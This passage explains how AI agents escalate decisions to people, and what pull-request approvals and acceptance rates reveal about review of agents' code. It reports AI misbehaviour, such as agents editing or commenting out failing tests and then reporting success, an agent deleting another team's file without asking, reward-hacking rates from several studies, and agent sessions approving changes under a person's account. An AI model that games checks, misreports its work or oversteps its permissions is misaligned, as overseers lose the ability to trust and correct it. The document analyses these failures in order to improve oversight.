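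If agents had to ask before every irreversible action, most would rarely have to stop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls made through the company's public API. Only 0.8 per cent, or about one in 125, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. A customer-service agent that sends emails all day would have to stop far more often.

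### What the agent sends

A poor request leaves the person to repeat the agent's investigation. Suppose the agent writes only that the ticket is ambiguous and asks whether to go ahead with the date function. The programmer would have to open the ticket, find the function and guess what "go ahead" covers, and a busy one might just say yes. A better request gives the proposed action, the reason, the risk and the alternatives:

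| Part | What the agent could write |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Show the customer's local date on the invoice page, without changing the shared date function |
| Reason | The ticket says the date is wrong but names no time zone. The customer received the invoice on 1 March and the page shows 28 February |
| Risk | The monthly sales report uses the same function, so changing it would move this invoice from February's sales to March's |
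| Alternatives | Keep the London date and label it "London time", or change the function and adjust the report to match |
| If nobody answers | Write the tests that don't depend on the answer and leave the page as it is |

The programmer can answer this in a minute, or forward it to an accountant who doesn't read code. But the agent can only list risks it has found. If it never searched for other uses of the date function, its message would leave out the sales report and still look just as thorough.

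A clear explanation can also lead someone to approve a bad action. Auto mode's classifier doesn't use explanations, but a person usually needs them, so the message should link to the evidence for each claim, such as the line where the sales report calls the function.

### While the agent waits

In an interactive session, the agent asks the user, who is often still at the keyboard. Anthropic found that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. A background agent may need to send a notification or comment on the ticket instead. The person who assigned the work isn't always the right one to ask. An agent might get a database password from a programmer, for example, but need to ask an accountant which month an invoice belongs in.

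Whoever sets up the agent must also decide what happens if nobody replies. The agent can wait, continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, or give up after a deadline. It can also proceed with its preferred option unless someone objects within a set time. That may be acceptable for the wording of a heading on a branch, but would be reckless for a change to the live database.

To resume, the program adds the person's answer to the stored conversation and calls the model again. The agent should reread the relevant files before continuing, because they may have changed while it waited. If a colleague edited the date function overnight, an agent relying on its earlier reading could overwrite the colleague's work or propose a fix that no longer fits. An approval should cover only the action described in the request, as a user's override does in Codex.

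### Why Claude Code stops

Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns from interactive Claude Code sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
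| To request missing passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

About a third of these stops happened because the agent lacked something, such as a test result or a password. Giving the agent a test environment and the right access might reduce them, but better confidence estimates would do little. Nearly half were about which approach to take or what the user meant, and in those the agent's judgement about when to ask matters most.

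The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked users to approve most actions by default. Auto mode has since become the default and discourages clarifying questions, so the mix may have changed.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. It warns, however, that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the result.

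An agent with no awareness of its uncertainty could produce the same pattern, because complex tasks usually have more steps. An agent with a fixed 1 per cent chance of asking a question at each step would ask at least one in about 10 per cent of ten-step tasks and 26 per cent of thirty-step tasks. To find out whether an agent stops at the right moments, researchers need to know which tasks called for a question.

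### Experiments with incomplete instructions

Researchers can create such tasks by removing information from complete ones. They can then count missed questions, where the agent needed to ask and didn't, and needless ones, where it already had what it needed. In this invented example, two agents each receive 100 tickets, 40 of them incomplete:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete tickets on which it asked | 30 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
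| Complete tickets on which it asked | 6 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Tickets with a question | 36 | 36 |
| Missed questions | 25% | 70% |
| Needless questions | 10% | 40% |

The agents ask equally often, so a usage log like Anthropic's wouldn't show a difference between them. But B is more likely to ask when the ticket is complete than when it isn't.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested models on incomplete versions of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The models struggled to tell incomplete instructions from complete ones. When they interacted with the user on incomplete tasks, they got vital information and performed up to 74 per cent better than without it. With a gain of that size, a model that solved 20 per cent of the tasks alone would solve about 35 per cent. The models tested are now old, but the findings suggest that recognising the need for a question was a bigger obstacle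 than using the answer.

A team could get around that obstacle by requiring a round of questions before every task. At the earlier price of $5 of a person's time per ticket, this would cost $500 for the 100 tickets in the example. If the answers fixed all 40 incomplete tickets, the questions would save money if an incomplete ticket otherwise caused more than $12.50 of rework on average, or about 13 minutes at $60 an hour.

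The burden of questions also depends on what the agent asks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) analysed 700 incomplete software tasks to find which kinds of information were most closely associated with success. It used Shapley values, which average the contribution of each kind of information over different combinations of the others. It also examined which questions users could answer, since a user who reports a bug may not know which function causes it. CLARITI, a model trained to ask relevant and answerable questions, matched GPT-5's score of 36.8 per cent while asking 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

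In that experiment, the agent asked all its questions before starting work. This works when the ticket is missing information, but some questions arise only after work has begun. For example, nobody would think to ask about the sales report before finding that it uses the date function.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) applies a similar order to software built from scratch. Nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each receive 100 tasks with incomplete requirements and question a simulated client. One score measures how well the agent can then answer questions about the requirements, and another is the share of finished programs that pass every acceptance test. The separate scores help show whether an agent failed because it misunderstood the client or because it couldn't write the program. One weakness is that GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models tested, also plays the client and the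 judge.

Tests with simulated users probably understate the drawbacks of asking questions. Simulated users reply immediately and don't get annoyed by a fifth question, whereas the accountant may be on holiday or may not know the answer either.

### Handover in customer service

A programmer can usually answer a coding agent's questions, but a customer often can't answer a customer service agent's, because the company has to make the decision. If a customer wants a refund above the agent's limit, for example, the agent has to bring in an employee while the customer waits. Customer service is still a small part of agent use on Anthropic's API, where no field outside software accounts for more than a few per cent of tool calls.

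The triggers are similar to those in coding. The agent may not find an answer, may lack access to the customer's account, or may have failed twice to understand the problem. A company can also set rules that apply however confident the agent is, such as sending every injury complaint or legal threat to a person. The clearest trigger is a customer asking for a person, and an agent that responds by suggesting another article is overriding the customer's decision.

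In a good handover, the agent tells the employee what the customer wants, what it has checked and what it has already promised. Otherwise, the customer has to start again. The employee also needs the full conversation, because a summary might leave out the agent's mistakes.

Companies often judge these agents by the share of conversations they resolve without an employee. Intercom, which has sold its support agent Fin at 99 cents per resolution, has counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer helped or left without asking for more help. The count can therefore include customers who gave up.

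Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations and passes 300 to employees. Of the other 700 customers, 250 say the answer helped and 450 leave without comment. The company counts all 700 as resolved and reports a resolution rate of 70 per cent. If 30 per cent of the silent customers still had their problem, the true rate is 56.5 per cent. If 60 of those 135 customers contact the company again within a week, subtracting them would lower the reported rate to 64 per cent. The other 75 would still count as resolved, though some may have cancelled their accounts.

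Some customers leave satisfied with a wrong answer. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him about C$650 in damages. The chatbot's answer seemed clear, so Moffatt had no reason to ask for a person. If Air Canada had counted every conversation that a customer left quietly as a success, it would probably have counted his.

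Making handover harder raises the reported resolution rate, so a vendor paid per resolution earns more. To measure the effect on customers, a company could randomly pass some conversations to employees earlier than usual, then compare refunds, repeat contacts and cancellations between the two groups. A cheaper method is to call back a random sample of the customers who left without comment.

### Confident errors

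An agent that escalates only when its confidence is low will not escalate the errors it makes with high confidence. In the earlier invented example of 200 actions, an agent that handed over every action below 95 per cent confidence would show a person only 36 of its 56 errors. Real agents may do worse, judging by the weak confidence estimates that Kaddour and colleagues found.

Policy rules can catch some confident errors because they apply whether or not the agent has doubts. A rule that the finance team must approve any change affecting the sales report would stop the invoice fix even if the agent were certain of it. But someone has to foresee the danger and know which code affects the report.

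### Agents that cheat and report success

Cheating can also remove the signs that would trigger an escalation. Suppose the agent can't get its Auckland test to pass, so it edits the test to expect the wrong date. The test passes, the count of repeated failures resets to zero, and the agent reports that it has fixed the page.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security start-up launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Asking the other team first would have prevented the deletion.

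The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. The last column below gives the calculated number of runs a team would have to inspect for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one cheat. The calculation assumes that every run has the same independent risk of cheating and that the inspector recognises cheating when it occurs.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Runs to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
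| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 271 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance, but models with similar rates may not differ. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent, the confidence interval is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The rates on a team's own tasks could be higher or lower. Because the best models cheat so rarely, a team learns very little from inspecting twenty of their finished tasks and finding no cheating.

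How a team accepts work can affect how much agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. Agreement between agents is therefore a less reliable measure of confidence, because agents that share their work may agree on the same cheat.

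Asking the agent afterwards doesn't reliably expose the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, defining it as going outside the permitted scope or taking an action the rules explicitly prohibit. All five frontier models cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when asked later, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. The institute used an automated monitor that may have missed some cases, so it treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

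Explicit instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested several instructions on 22 models, and the strictest cut cheating on security tasks from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent.

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, would require a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under this rule, the agent with the failing Auckland test would leave the test alone and report that it couldn't make the page pass. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes the 37-page code as a guide for developing models in 2027 and beyond, so there is no evidence yet of its effect on their behaviour.

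A model that follows the rule will appear to complete fewer tasks than one that cheats without getting caught, so a team that compares models by the number of tickets they close would favour the one that cheats. The team could instead count "could not complete" as a valid result that sends the ticket to a person, and keep some of its tests where the agent can't read or change them.

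## How background agents submit pull requests for approval

Tests that an agent can't edit protect a team only if they run before the agent's work reaches the main code. A pull request leaves time to run them and for a person to review the result.

### The invoice ticket from assignment to merge

Suppose the programmer assigns the invoice ticket to GitHub's cloud agent, Copilot, after adding that the page should show the customer's local date. The work could go like this:

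1. Copilot gets a temporary copy of the code, rewrites the date function, adds a test with an Auckland customer and runs the tests.
2. It pushes its branch and opens a draft pull request, with a description of the change and a link to the ticket.
3. The repository's own automated checks wait until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows".
4. One check fails because some old customer records have no time zone. The programmer mentions @copilot in a comment, and the agent pushes a correction that uses London time for those customers.
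5. A colleague notices that the monthly sales report calls the same function and asks for a separate one for the invoice page. Copilot pushes that too, and the checks run again.
6. The programmer marks the draft as ready, the colleague approves it, and one of them merges it.

Step 3 requires a click because the checks may have access to passwords and other secrets, which the agent's code could misuse as soon as it runs. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises particular care with edits to the files that define the checks. Waiting for the click also slows the agent down, since it can't respond to failures until the checks have run. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators waive the click.

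If the repository requires approvals, the programmer who assigned the ticket can't supply one. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains that this rule is meant to keep the review independent. Otherwise one person could request a change, glance at it and release it.

### What branch protection enforces

GitHub's *About protected branches* lists the rules a team can turn on. Each one checks something narrower than the team probably cares about:

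| Rule | What the server checks | What it leaves to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Required approvals | Enough reviewers with write access have approved | How closely they read the change |
| Code-owner review | The owners of the affected code have approved | Whether other code depends on it |
| Required checks | Every named check has passed, or doesn't apply | Whether the tests cover the problem |
| Fresh approval after new commits | Somebody has approved the latest version | Whether they reread all of it |
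| Resolved conversations | Somebody has marked each comment as resolved | Whether the answer was right |

Suppose the finance team owns the file that produces the sales report. The agent's first version edits the date function, which is in a different file, so the server wouldn't request finance's approval even though the edit changes the report.

Some of the default settings can let code merge without proper checks or review. A skipped check counts as a pass. Any person or program with write access can report a check's result, unless the team specifies which app must report it. Requiring fresh approval after new commits is optional, and without that requirement an agent can add commits after a reviewer has approved, and the unread code can merge under the old approval. The rules also exempt administrators by default, so an agent running with an administrator's credentials could merge its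 own work.

Administrators who let Copilot approve pull requests on GitHub can limit its approvals to certain files. New commits cancel Copilot's approval as they would a person's.

### Two systems in production

The music service Spotify and the payments company Stripe have each built a background agent. Spotify began work on its agent, Honk, in February 2025, according to its *1,500+ PRs Later*. Stripe's *Minions* describes agents that go from a Slack message to a finished branch without supervision. The volumes in the table come from InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) and the second part of Stripe's *Minions*.

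| | Spotify's Honk | Stripe's minions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical tasks | Updating code and settings across many repositories; requests from Slack | Small fixes, unreliable tests and other requests, mostly from Slack |
| Merged pull requests | 1,000 every ten days | More than 1,300 a week |
| Checks before review | Formatting, builds and tests | Code-style checks, then at most two rounds of tests |
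| Who approves | Usually the team that owns the code, sometimes the engineer running the migration | A second engineer, after the one who requested the change has looked at it |

Spotify already had a system, Fleet Management, that used scripts to make the same change in thousands of software components. Scripts cut the time for 70 per cent of the components from nearly a year to under a week, but the rest had too many special cases. One script for updating Java dependencies had grown to more than 20,000 lines. With Honk, an engineer writes instructions in ordinary language instead of a script. Fleet Management still chooses the repositories, opens the pull requests and tracks them. Spotify estimates that this saves 60 to 90 per cent of the time needed to write such changes by hand.

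Spotify worries most about a pull request that passes its checks but does the wrong thing, because reviewers struggle to spot one among thousands of similar changes. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes how programs called verifiers format, build and test the code to catch problems earlier. Each verifier starts automatically when it detects the relevant type of project. The agent can call the verifiers while it works, but it can't see how they work. If one fails at the end, the pull request doesn't open.

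Early agents got around such checks, for example by commenting out failing tests or switching to an older version of Java. Spotify therefore added a second model as a judge, which compared the finished change with the instructions. It rejected about a quarter of sessions, and the agent corrected its work in half of those. Spotify's chief architect, Niklas Gustavsson, recalls in Anthropic's *Office Hours* that the judge raised the success rate from between 20 and 30 per cent to 80. These figures can't describe the same period, since a judge that rejects only a quarter of sessions can't raise the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. The judge also blocked valid changes, and Spotify removed it once better models made it unnecessary.

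Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports more than 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests, most of them merged without human involvement. Scripts must have produced nearly all of these, because Honk would need almost 70 years to reach that number at its March 2026 rate. Review has become the bottleneck for Honk, and Spotify has responded partly by letting the engineer running a migration approve its pull requests. This removes the independent review that GitHub's rule for Copilot is meant to protect.

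A Stripe minion works on a devbox, a cloud machine that is ready in ten seconds and has no access to real customer data or production systems. Stripe doesn't use permission prompts because mistakes can't spread beyond the machine. The minion follows a "blueprint" that mixes fixed steps, such as running the code-style checks, with open-ended ones, such as carrying out the task. Stripe then runs the relevant tests from a collection of more than three million. If some fail and have no automatic fix, the minion gets one more attempt, and after the second round the branch goes back to the engineer. This fixed rule for escalating repeated failures also limits what Stripe spends on tests.

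The engineer can ask for changes, edit the code by hand or open the pull request and find a reviewer. Two people therefore see each change, and the engineer knows what it was for. By the time InfoQ (2026) covered the system in March, output had risen from 1,000 to 1,300 pull requests a week, and a person still reviewed every one.

### How often people merge agents' work

Both companies publish counts of merged pull requests, but these don't show how many others people rejected. Public repositories record both outcomes. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers made using Claude Code, in 157 projects between February and April 2025, with 567 that the same developers had made without it. Projects merged 83.8 per cent of the pull requests made with Claude Code and 91.0 per cent of the others.

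Among merged pull requests, 54.9 per cent of Claude Code's and 58.5 per cent of the developers' own had no further commits. About 46 per cent of all Claude Code pull requests were therefore merged as first submitted, compared with 53 per cent of the developers' own. The revisions people asked for were most often bug fixes. Developers then used Claude Code mainly as an interactive tool, so many had probably corrected its work before opening the pull request, and an agent working alone might have done worse.

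AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests, allows larger comparisons. Its subset for popular repositories, those with at least 100 GitHub stars, contains 33,596 pull requests by five agents, mostly from the first seven months of 2025. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports that projects had merged 71.5 per cent of these pull requests, closed 21.6 per cent without merging and left 6.9 per cent open.

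Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, used 7,156 pull requests from the same subset. They kept only closed ones from projects with permissive licences, and only if somebody other than the creator had reviewed or commented on them. The overall merge rate hardly changed, at 69.3 per cent, but the rates for individual agents did:

| Agent | Merged, whole subset | Merged, after the filter |
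|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 77.9% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 61.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 68.0% |

Codex's lead over Copilot shrinks from 40 percentage points to 10. The first column counts open pull requests as unmerged, and Copilot had an unusually large share of those. The filter also removed most of Codex's pull requests. It kept 2,002 of them and 2,194 of Copilot's, although Codex had opened more than four times as many as Copilot (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026, *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*).

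These percentages describe an early period, and AIDev had grown to 7.7 million pull requests by the end of March 2026. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) collected a newer sample of Claude Code pull requests from public repositories. About 92 per cent of those from late May and early June 2026 merged within a week, but roughly two-thirds were in the submitter's own repository.

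### Why projects reject them

A rejection doesn't always mean that the code was bad. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests from AIDev. In 35.7 per cent, the agent had clearly failed, with evidence such as failed tests or a reviewer reporting that the change didn't work. Another 31.2 per cent were closed for process reasons, such as duplication, being overtaken by other work or inactivity. The remaining 33.1 per cent had no visible reason for rejection.

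In Peralta and colleagues' study, agents' failures caused 53 per cent of the rejections with a visible reason. Depending on the reasons for the unexplained rejections, the share among all rejections could be anywhere from 36 to 69 per cent, so the evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that agents' failures don't cause most rejections. Watanabe and colleagues had the same problem with Claude Code, because 64.1 per cent of its rejected pull requests were closed without explanation. Developers had opened another 5.4 per cent only to run the automated checks and never meant to merge them.

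Another common cause is that reviewers abandon the pull request, according to earlier work summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). The paper also reports that projects merge larger changes less often. Nachuma and Zibran found that pull requests with at least one review were much more likely to merge, possibly because reviewers spend their time on the promising ones. Yoshioka and colleagues found that each extra reviewer comment went with 2.7 per cent higher odds of merging for people's pull requests but 2.8 per cent lower odds for agents'.

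Merged pull requests can also involve human work that the merge status doesn't show. In 7.7 per cent of the 364 merged cases that Peralta and colleagues read, the agent revised its change after feedback, and in another 7.7 per cent a reviewer added commits. Nearly all of these involved Copilot or Devin. Most of the rest were merged with no visible revision, which could mean that the code was correct or that nobody reviewed it closely.

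### Why acceptance rates mislead

An agent's overall acceptance rate depends partly on the tasks it receives. In Pinna and colleagues' data, projects accepted 82.1 per cent of documentation changes and 66.1 per cent of new features. At those rates, an agent whose pull requests were 80 per cent documentation and 20 per cent features would have 79 per cent of them accepted. An equally capable agent with the proportions reversed would have 69 per cent accepted. Workloads did differ between agents in that sample, with features making up 52.5 per cent of Claude Code's pull requests and bug fixes making up 41.6 per cent of Copilot's.

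The person who asked for the work often decides whether to merge it. Yoshioka and colleagues found that the submitter had merged 77.5 per cent of merged pull requests from agents, compared with 57.6 per cent of those from people. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from Hua's study, authors merged 95 per cent themselves, and 90 per cent had no approval from any other account. A merge in these cases shows that the author was satisfied, which is closer to accepting a copilot's suggestion than to passing a review.

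*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) seems to contradict this. In its sample, the share of agents' pull requests that received no review fell from more than 50 per cent to about 12 per cent by February 2026, slightly below the share for people's pull requests. But the study averages across projects and identifies agents by their accounts, whereas Hua's sample consists of pull requests from people's own accounts. A review can also consist of comments without an approval. Both findings could be true if projects have learned to review pull requests from agents that act as outside contributors, while developers who run an agent themselves mostly don't ask anyone else to review its work.

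Acceptance also depends on the project's habits. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster. Projects that had merged few earlier pull requests from agents accepted 33 per cent of these attempts, while those that had merged most of them accepted 84 per cent. The fix's content and whether it came with tests made no detectable difference. When Qi and colleagues ran 30 of the merged fixes, 18 delivered the promised improvement, as did six of the 23 rejected fixes they managed to run. The decisions may therefore partly reflect quality, but the two groups were small and selected differently.

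An acceptance rate that is already high also has little room to rise. In June 2026 a US government order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a leading coding benchmark. Hua found that the same developers' merge rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 (95 per cent confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Developers may have been giving both models tasks that either could do. An acceptance rate above 90 per cent may reflect a capable agent, easy tasks or users who approve nearly everything.

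### Which tasks suit a finished pull request

Acceptance rates by task type are still a rough guide to where late approval is safe. Pinna and colleagues found the highest rates for routine chores (84.0 per cent) and documentation, and the lowest for tests (61.5 per cent) and performance (55.4 per cent). Reviewers may be less strict about documentation. But chores such as updating a dependency are also safe to approve late because the goal is clear in advance, automated checks can detect most failures, and a revert undoes the change.

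Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a migration where this approach worked for only some of the code. A team had to move about 1,800 data pipelines, built with three software frameworks, off two old datasets. In two of the frameworks, most teams wrote similar code. Honk often guessed wrongly which new field replaced each old one when the migration team had merely adapted a guide written for engineers, but it performed well once its instructions listed the exact replacements. Teams used the third framework, Scio, in such varied ways that the migration team gave up on automating that part of the migration.

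Some replacements depended on what a team used the data for. Honk's instructions were to leave those fields alone and add a comment linking to the guide, so that the owning team could decide. Most of the repositories also had no unit tests, so the owners had to test the changes by hand before merging. The project produced 240 pull requests and, by Spotify's estimate, saved ten weeks of engineering work. The real saving was probably smaller, because ten weeks was also the estimate for migrating all 1,800 pipelines by hand.

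Work that depends on an unsettled choice needs a decision before anyone writes code. Of the 30 unmerged pull requests that Nachuma and Zibran examined closely, ten failed because reviewers disagreed with the design, more than for any other reason. Comments on individual lines can't easily repair a design, and by then the code is written and reviewers have spent time reading it. Having reviewers approve a short plan first would expose the same disagreement with less work. Spotify does a version of this for requests made in Slack, where one agent discusses the task with the employee before writing the instructions for Honk.

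A quick check at the start can prevent other rejections. Before assigning a ticket, somebody can look for existing work on the same problem or split a large change into parts that a reviewer can read. For performance work, the team can agree on a measurement first, since only 11 per cent of the fixes that Qi and colleagues studied came with a performance test or benchmark.

The invoice ticket becomes suitable for a background agent once the accountants have decided that the page should show the customer's date and the sales report should keep the London date. With both decisions in the ticket, the change is small, and a test can cover each requirement.

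## What a human approval shows

When the colleague approves the invoice change, GitHub records the account that approved it, the version of the code, the verdict and the time. Someone who reads the entry later will probably also assume that a person read the change, understood it and decided to accept it. Manji (2026) points out in *Who Approved This?* that controls requiring a second person's approval assume that an account stands for a person. Coding agents that work through people's accounts break that assumption. Even when a real person approves a change, they may have spent an hour reading it or only glanced at it.

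### How often reviewers leave a trace

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked for signs of review on 33,596 agent pull requests, the same subset of AIDev that Nachuma and Zibran used. Of these, 61 per cent had no recorded review, another 23 per cent had comments only from AI reviewers, and about 16 per cent had a person take part.

These figures don't show how many changes people read. Duma and colleagues count a pull request without review comments as unreviewed, so the 61 per cent would include any that a maintainer studied line by line and approved without comment, and the 16 per cent would include any that a maintainer only glanced at before typing "lgtm" (looks good to me).

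Some projects also review very little, whoever wrote the code. Duma and colleagues therefore compared 9,616 agent pull requests with 5,574 by people in the same repositories:

| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI reviewers | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

Agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to be reviewed than people's. People took part in reviewing 30.1 per cent of agents' pull requests and 30.8 per cent of people's. But among pull requests with any review, people had reviewed 8.1 per cent of agents' without AI reviewers, compared with 25.2 per cent of people's.

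On pull requests written by agents, 26 per cent of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix formatting errors, compared with 1.6 per cent on pull requests written by people. Some of the recorded human participation was therefore operating the agent rather than judging its work. Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so these differences may not be due to authorship alone.

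Whether an agent's pull request has a recorded review depends more on the project than on any of this. In the repositories outside the comparison, 74 per cent of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, against 29 per cent in the repositories it included.

Most of these pull requests date from 2025, and review has probably become more common since. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index still in development, found a human reviewer on 45.5 per cent of 268 agent pull requests merged between mid-July and mid-August 2026. Its sample covers repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 51 per cent. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 16 per cent because the index counts only merged pull requests.

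### What reviewers want before they start

A reviewer can judge a change properly only if the pull request contains enough to judge. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries when they consider an agent's change worth reviewing. Of these, 78 per cent had reviewed at least ten such changes. Their answers centre on four requirements:

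| Requirement | Share of respondents | On the invoice ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded scope | 51.0% postpone or skip very large changes that nobody has split up | Change the date on the invoice page and nothing else |
| Rationale | 56.9% want a clear description first; 64.9% postpone or skip if it is vague or generic | Explain why the sales report keeps London dates |
| Validation | 66.5% want tests or other checks to pass first; 51.0% postpone or skip if behaviour changes without tests | Test an Auckland invoice and February's sales total |
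| Named owner | 41.8% look for evidence that a known person will maintain the code | Name a programmer who will answer if the sales figures move |

Only 19.2 per cent said they apply the same criteria whoever wrote the change.

Most respondents wanted more than passing automated checks before accepting an AI's refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Once the checks had passed, 19.7 per cent said they would probably accept it without further explanation, compared with 52.3 per cent for a person's refactoring. The gap was much smaller for low-risk clean-up (73.6 per cent for an AI's version against 86.2 per cent for a person's). It was also small for security-sensitive code (5.4 against 8.4 per cent), where most respondents wanted an explanation whoever wrote the code.

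Refactoring makes sense as the extreme case, because refactored code can pass every test and still change something no test covers, such as the sales report. But the true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these gaps, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation, which may have prompted respondents to ask for it.

Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to a reviewer when a pull request looks complete but its purpose, scope, testing or ownership is unsettled. A polished description used to suggest that the author understood the change, but an agent can now write one in seconds, along with the tests.

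When judging newcomers who submit AI-written code, 82.4 per cent of respondents gave a lot of weight to a professional response to feedback, and only 23.4 per cent to an active GitHub profile. Rahman and colleagues argue that responding well is hard without understanding the change. But a good response is weak evidence of understanding, because GitHub's agent answers review comments itself when somebody mentions it. A named owner is harder to fake, provided the person has agreed to the role and the agent hasn't just filled in a name.

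The respondents volunteered and described their own habits, so the survey is better evidence of what reviewers ask for than of what they enforce when they are busy.

### The approvals at Bashi AI

Bashi AI, a London start-up, makes software that helps credit funds analyse borrowers' financial documents. Prospective clients wanted to know how it protects those documents, so the company began preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an independent examination of a service company's controls. Adam Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Two engineers reviewed pull requests and wrote code, also with the help of agents. No agent had its own GitHub account, so each one used a person's account.

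The company required every change to the main code to have a passing check and an approval from an account other than the author's. Enforcement lapsed at times in the early weeks, and some changes merged without the required approval or check. The rule held from 3 October 2026. Over the next two weeks, 263 pull requests merged, not counting routine updates by a dependency bot. Manji confirmed from GitHub's records that every one had both the approval and the passing check on the exact version that merged.

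For 71 of the 263, or 27 per cent, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted from Manji's account. Usually, one session reviewed an engineer's pull request, confirmed that the checks had passed on the latest version and approved it under Manji's login. Sometimes the session was passing on Manji's decision, and at other times Manji had left the decision to sessions with instructions to look for faults. Manji kept no record of which was which, so the 71 could include many human decisions or very few.

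| Step | What the evidence establishes for the 71 | What nobody can now establish |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the change | An engineer's account opened it, and 57 carry signs of an agent's work | How much an agent wrote |
| Reviewing it | An agent session examined it beforehand | Whether any person read it |
| Deciding to accept it | Nothing | Whether Manji or the session decided |
| Recording the approval | An agent session submitted it through Manji's account | Whether Manji had asked for that particular approval |
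| Merging it | Usually Manji's account, through a session or script | On whose instruction |

GitHub's records contain the account names in this table and signs that an agent worked on the 57 changes, such as a line crediting the agent as co-author. The evidence that agents submitted the approvals comes from session transcripts on Manji's computer, and Claude Code deletes those transcripts after about 30 days. An auditor the following spring would have found 71 approvals that looked like ordinary ones by the technical lead.

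The other 192 merged pull requests were approved from the engineers' accounts, and Manji's sessions had opened 185 of them. These approvals can't all be counted as human decisions either, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. One engineer said that review agents read the change, run the tests and draft the review, then the engineer checks their findings and decides what to post. When asked whether they had read and understood every changed line, this engineer answered 3 out of 5 and the other answered 4.

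Human approval is a real check, but a reviewer who confirms that an agent's findings are correct can still miss whatever the agent missed.

### What an approval can hide

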